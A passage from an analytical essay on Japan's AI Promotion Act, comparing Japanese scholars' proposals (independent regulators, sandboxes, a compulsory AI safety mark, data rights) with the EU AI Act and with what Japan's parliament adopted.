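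Susumu Hirano, a law professor at Chuo University who sat on the government study group behind the Act, calls it "semi-hard law" in Science Portal's *Recognizing the risks of entrusting our lives to AI* (2026). He means that it lies between statutes with sanctions and mere guidelines. The label describes the Act's form better than its force. According to Hirano, the government told parliament that the Act allows it only to investigate, consider countermeasures and give guidance, and that companies need only make their best efforts to cooperate. This largely settles the doubt about Article 7, since it shows that the government does not think it can enforce cooperation, despite the word "must".

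Advice to a particular company under Article 16 would normally count as administrative guidance, so the company could refuse it and Article 32 of the Administrative Procedure Act would forbid reprisals. The government could defend naming a company to warn users about a dangerous product, but naming it because it had rejected advice would look like a penalty, and the AI Promotion Act provides for none.

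Hirano sees the Act as a preliminary step. Japanese lawmakers are reluctant to pass strict rules without evidence that they are needed, and many AI risks have not yet materialised. Investigations and better enforcement of existing law should reveal where the gaps are. Hirano cites the Equal Employment Opportunity Act as a precedent, since it began without regulatory force and gained it through later amendment.

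This order of events is bad for the people AI affects in the meantime. CSIS notes that EU authorities can act when a company skips a required process, while enforcement in Japan depends on whether harm has occurred. Someone therefore has to notice the harm first. Hirano became interested in the subject when students reported that companies had rejected them after AI interviews. The students did not know why and thought they could do nothing about it.

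The Act would not have helped them much. It creates no enforceable rights, as the International Bar Association's *Japan’s emerging framework for responsible AI* points out, so an applicant cannot sue a company just for ignoring the guidelines. The applicant would need a claim under another law and enough information about the software to bring it.

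## What might Japan adopt from the EU?

Terada's clearest statement on borrowing from the EU is about data protection and communications law, not AI law. In *EU情報通信法制と行政組織* ("EU information and communications law and administrative organisation"), the final report on a 2017–2019 research project, Terada (2020) writes that Japan wants a legal system of its own but could build the EU's independent supervisory bodies and practical approach to enforcement into those two fields. Japan had no AI statute then and the EU had not yet published its AI bill, so Terada was not advising on either.

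Regulators' independence remains an issue in both fields. Japan's communications ministry both promotes and regulates the telecommunications industry, whereas EU law requires national regulators to be separate from the companies they supervise and to take no instructions from politicians on individual decisions.

Japan has already moved towards the EU model in data protection. Terada and Itakura attribute the creation of the Personal Information Protection Commission to the GDPR's influence. The Commission started work in January 2016, more than two years before the GDPR applied, so any influence must have come from the drafting of the GDPR or from older European law. When Terada brought the Kassel law professor Alexander Roßnagel to Tokyo and Kyoto in late 2019, participants still discussed the independence of the data protection supervisor as a problem for Japan.

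### Does AI need its own regulator?

Terada came closest to a recommendation on AI in *Administrative Organizations and the Development of Advanced Technology* (July 2019), which looked at how the EU and Japan regulate large online platforms, partly through soft law. Terada concluded that the growth of AI and big data would make an independent regulatory body necessary, but the abstract does not describe the powers this body should have.

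In the 2022 comment sheet, Terada raises the idea of Japan adopting something from the EU only in the questions about a new AI review committee and the Personal Information Protection Commission. The question about the Commission must be about Japan, but the committee question appears under a point about EU member states, and Terada does not specify which system it concerns.

Terada now leads a research project on trustworthy generative AI. One of its aims is to consider setting up a body to assess risks, along with the legal framework it would need.

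The Personal Information Protection Commission is the obvious candidate to oversee AI, because it is independent and already deals with some AI cases. In August 2019 it issued its first formal recommendation, to the company behind the job-hunting site Rikunabi, which had used an algorithm to predict how likely students were to turn down job offers and had sold the scores to employers. The Commission objected to how the company had handled the students' data and consent, but its remit did not cover whether the scores were accurate or fair. Its remit also excludes many AI risks that involve no personal data, such as a faulty robot. To cover AI properly, the Commission would need new powers and a different kind of staff.

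The Japanese government also set up an AI Safety Institute in February 2024. It develops methods for evaluating AI, which is part of what a risk-assessment body would do, but it cannot order companies to do anything.

### Which uses of AI should the law regulate?

In a second article from 2019, *A Framework of AI and Governance (Regulation)*, Terada argues that lawmakers should plan for a transitional period in which AI gradually changes society, rather than for a future in which it is everywhere. They should look for fields where AI cannot quickly replace the existing system but might do so later. If people will still have to be responsible for a field in the future, regulation should keep it from being handed over to AI.

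This is an argument for some binding rules. Three years later, the same scholar warned that stricter regulation in Japan could go too far. The two positions are compatible if the protected fields are few, but the abstract does not list any.

Terada's test also differs from that of the EU AI Act, which classifies uses mostly by how much harm they could do and allows high-risk uses that meet its requirements. Terada asks who should answer for a decision, which could rule out AI even where it performs well. The two approaches are similar for AI used in courts. The Act permits AI that helps judges apply the law, as a high-risk use, but according to its recitals the final decision must remain with a human.

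Terada's argument about responsibility has probably held up better than the argument about what AI can replace. Any list of tasks that AI could not easily take over in 2019 would need constant revision as software improves, but the reasons for wanting a human judge would still apply.

### Regulatory sandboxes

Terada also wrote a 45-page article in 2019 on special zones and regulatory sandboxes. KAKEN gives only its title and page numbers, so Terada's view of sandboxes is unknown.

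Japan has had a national sandbox scheme since 2018. It works in four steps:

1. A company consults a single contact office in the Cabinet Secretariat.
2. It submits a plan that limits who takes part and for how long.
3. The ministers responsible for the industry and for the relevant law hear an expert committee and decide whether to approve the plan.
4. The company runs the trial with participants who have consented and reports the results, which the ministries use to decide whether the law should change.

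The scheme does not let a company break the law, and the limits on a trial often keep it outside the rules in question. In 2019, for example, two start-ups tested electric scooters on university campuses, in areas closed to ordinary traffic. Trials on public roads followed under a separate scheme, and new traffic rules for scooters took effect in July 2023. In Japan's special zones, authorities can go further and relax advance checks on technologies such as drones and self-driving cars in return for closer monitoring.

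An EU sandbox instead helps a company comply with the AI Act. The company and a national authority agree on a plan for developing and testing a system, and the authority gives guidance along the way. At the end, the authority writes a report that the company can use to show that its system meets the requirements. If the company follows the plan and the guidance in good faith, the authority cannot fine it for breaching the Act during the trial. The company remains liable for any harm to others, and the authority can stop the trial if a serious risk appears.

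Japan has less need for this kind of sandbox, because the AI Promotion Act imposes no fines that companies would need protection from. Japanese AI companies are more likely to run into older laws on roads, medicine or finance, and the existing schemes were designed for those laws. The EU's final report could still be worth copying. A start-up that sells diagnostic software, for example, could show hospitals a public authority's account of how the software performed.

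### Combining soft law and hard law

On 15 December 2024, Terada spoke at a conference of Japan's Information Network Law Association in Hiroshima. According to its title, the talk was about finding a legal system that can respond to technological development, including by combining soft law and hard law. The project report gives no abstract, so it is unclear which duties Terada would have made binding. The government submitted its AI bill to parliament about ten weeks after the talk.

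Terada's work on data law shows more clearly what such a combination might look like. Japan's economy ministry has had guidelines on data-sharing contracts since 2018. The EU's Data Act goes further by giving users of connected devices a legal right to the data they generate and banning certain unfair terms in data-sharing contracts. Terada and Itakura think Japan could usefully write a right of access to certain data into law and keep standard contract guidelines alongside it.

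They also suggest that Japan consider:

- certifying data intermediaries, the companies that arrange for others to share data
- requiring intermediaries to notify users and report to the authorities when they pass data to other countries
- promoting data cooperatives, in which people or companies in a region or industry pool their data.

These are the most specific borrowings from the EU that Terada has proposed. The law would guarantee a few rights and guidelines would cover the details, an approach that could work for AI. But Terada and Itakura do not apply it to AI, and a right to data is easier to define than a right to fair treatment by an algorithm.

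### Making Japan's case in Europe

Terada also wants Japan to influence European rules while they are still being made, through its observer seat at the Council of Europe and several other channels. Terada thinks Japan should explain to the EU how the two differ in their attitudes to AI use and facial recognition, and in their level of "datafication".

Terada does not explain the term, but it probably refers to how far government and business had moved from paper to digital data, a shift that Japan was widely seen as slow to make. A country worried about using too little AI has a reason to write a law that promotes its use.

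The Council of Europe was a useful place for Japan to negotiate. Its AI committee drafted the first binding international treaty on AI, which Japan signed in February 2025. The treaty lets each country choose whether to apply its obligations directly to private companies or address them through other measures, which suits Japan's reliance on guidelines. The United States also wanted this flexibility, so it is hard to say how much Japan's arguments influenced the result.

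A company that sells facial recognition in Europe is unlikely to benefit from explaining a different attitude to the technology. Hiroyuki Sanbe, the lawyer whose 2022 presentation prompted Terada's comments, describes such a case in slides from February 2023, *EU・米国・中国におけるAI規制の動きとIT企業に求められる対応* ("AI regulation in the EU, US and China and what IT companies should do"). A Japanese company had supplied facial recognition to British police, and a court found the police's use of it unlawful under British law and the European Convention on Human Rights.

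Sanbe argues that if the EU's AI rules had existed at the time, the company would not have tried to sell to the police and might have succeeded in another market. This is speculative, because the court's main objection was that officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where, and the final AI Act still allows some police use of live facial recognition. But Sanbe makes a reasonable general point that a company can plan around a clear rule more easily than around a lawsuit.

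### Moving with other democracies

Sanbe would reduce Japan's legal differences from the EU and the US rather than explain them, as Terada would, because similar laws would make it easier for Japanese companies to export and for foreign companies to invest in Japan. Sanbe also thinks that relying on soft law alone would leave Japan exposed to security threats, and that people will reject AI products unless the law gives them a reason to trust those products. For example, Sanbe argues that the public will not accept self-driving cars if one hits a pedestrian and nobody knows who is liable.

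The argument depended on the main democracies moving in the same direction, but they did not. Sanbe expected the US Congress to pass a federal privacy bill with support from both parties, but the bill never passed. Canada's AI bill lapsed in January 2025.

South Korea is a better example for Sanbe's case. Its AI law, in force since January 2026, imposes duties on "high-impact" AI in fields such as healthcare and energy. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $21,000), and the law bans no uses outright. If Japan wanted binding duties without fines on the EU's scale, it could use South Korea's law as a model.

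### A Japanese safety mark for AI

Fumio Shimpo, a law professor at Keio University, has proposed the most ambitious borrowing. In *AI 規正論* ("Putting AI in order"), Shimpo (2023) argues that Japanese debate about the EU bill concentrated on its risk levels and missed the conformity assessment, the part that matters most for trade. Whoever sets the technical standards for that assessment decides which products can enter the market. Shimpo fears that Japanese companies, which tend to take compliance seriously, will obediently follow standards that others wrote.

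Shimpo objects that guidelines mainly reach companies that already care about AI governance and can afford it, and are just reference material for the rest. The economy ministry had similarly acknowledged in its own 2021 guidelines that companies might have too little incentive to use a non-binding text.

Under Shimpo's plan, companies would have to meet a technical standard for AI and display a mark showing that they had. One model is the PSE mark that Japan requires on electrical goods. That mark covers products, not online services, so parliament would have to amend the law behind it or pass a new one.

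An independent AI commission would set the criteria, certify compliance and supervise both companies and public bodies. Shimpo says Japan's privacy mark has no mutual recognition with the EU's equivalent because private organisations run it, and so wants the commission itself to do the certifying.

Shimpo recognises two difficulties. Foreign governments might call the mark a trade barrier, and international standards bodies were already ahead of Japan, so adopting their standards would be more realistic than writing separate Japanese ones. Since then, the EU has had to postpone its high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late, and a Japanese scheme built on standards could stall in the same way. Such a scheme could also be stricter than the EU's, since most providers under Annex III assess their own systems.

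### What the AI Promotion Act took up

Parliament took up the milder proposals and left out almost everything that would have required a regulator:

| Idea | Who proposed it | In the AI Promotion Act? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent body for AI | Terada; Shimpo | No. The prime minister leads the AI headquarters |
| Fields protected from replacement by AI | Terada | No |
| Compulsory standards and a mark | Shimpo | No |
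| AI principles in a framework law | Shimpo, in earlier work | Yes, in Article 3 |
| Rules similar to those of other democracies | Sanbe | In part. Guidelines must follow international norms, but there are no risk levels or fines |
| An active role in international rule-making | Terada | Yes, as one of the Act's principles |

The match does not show that lawmakers took these ideas from Terada, Shimpo or Sanbe. Several of the ideas were common in Japanese policy debate, and Japan was already promoting international AI principles before Terada wrote the comment sheet.

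Japan's largest gap is in independent supervision. If an Article 16 investigation found that a product central to the government's growth plans was harming people, the officials responsible for the investigation would answer to the ministers in the AI headquarters, whose main task is to promote AI.
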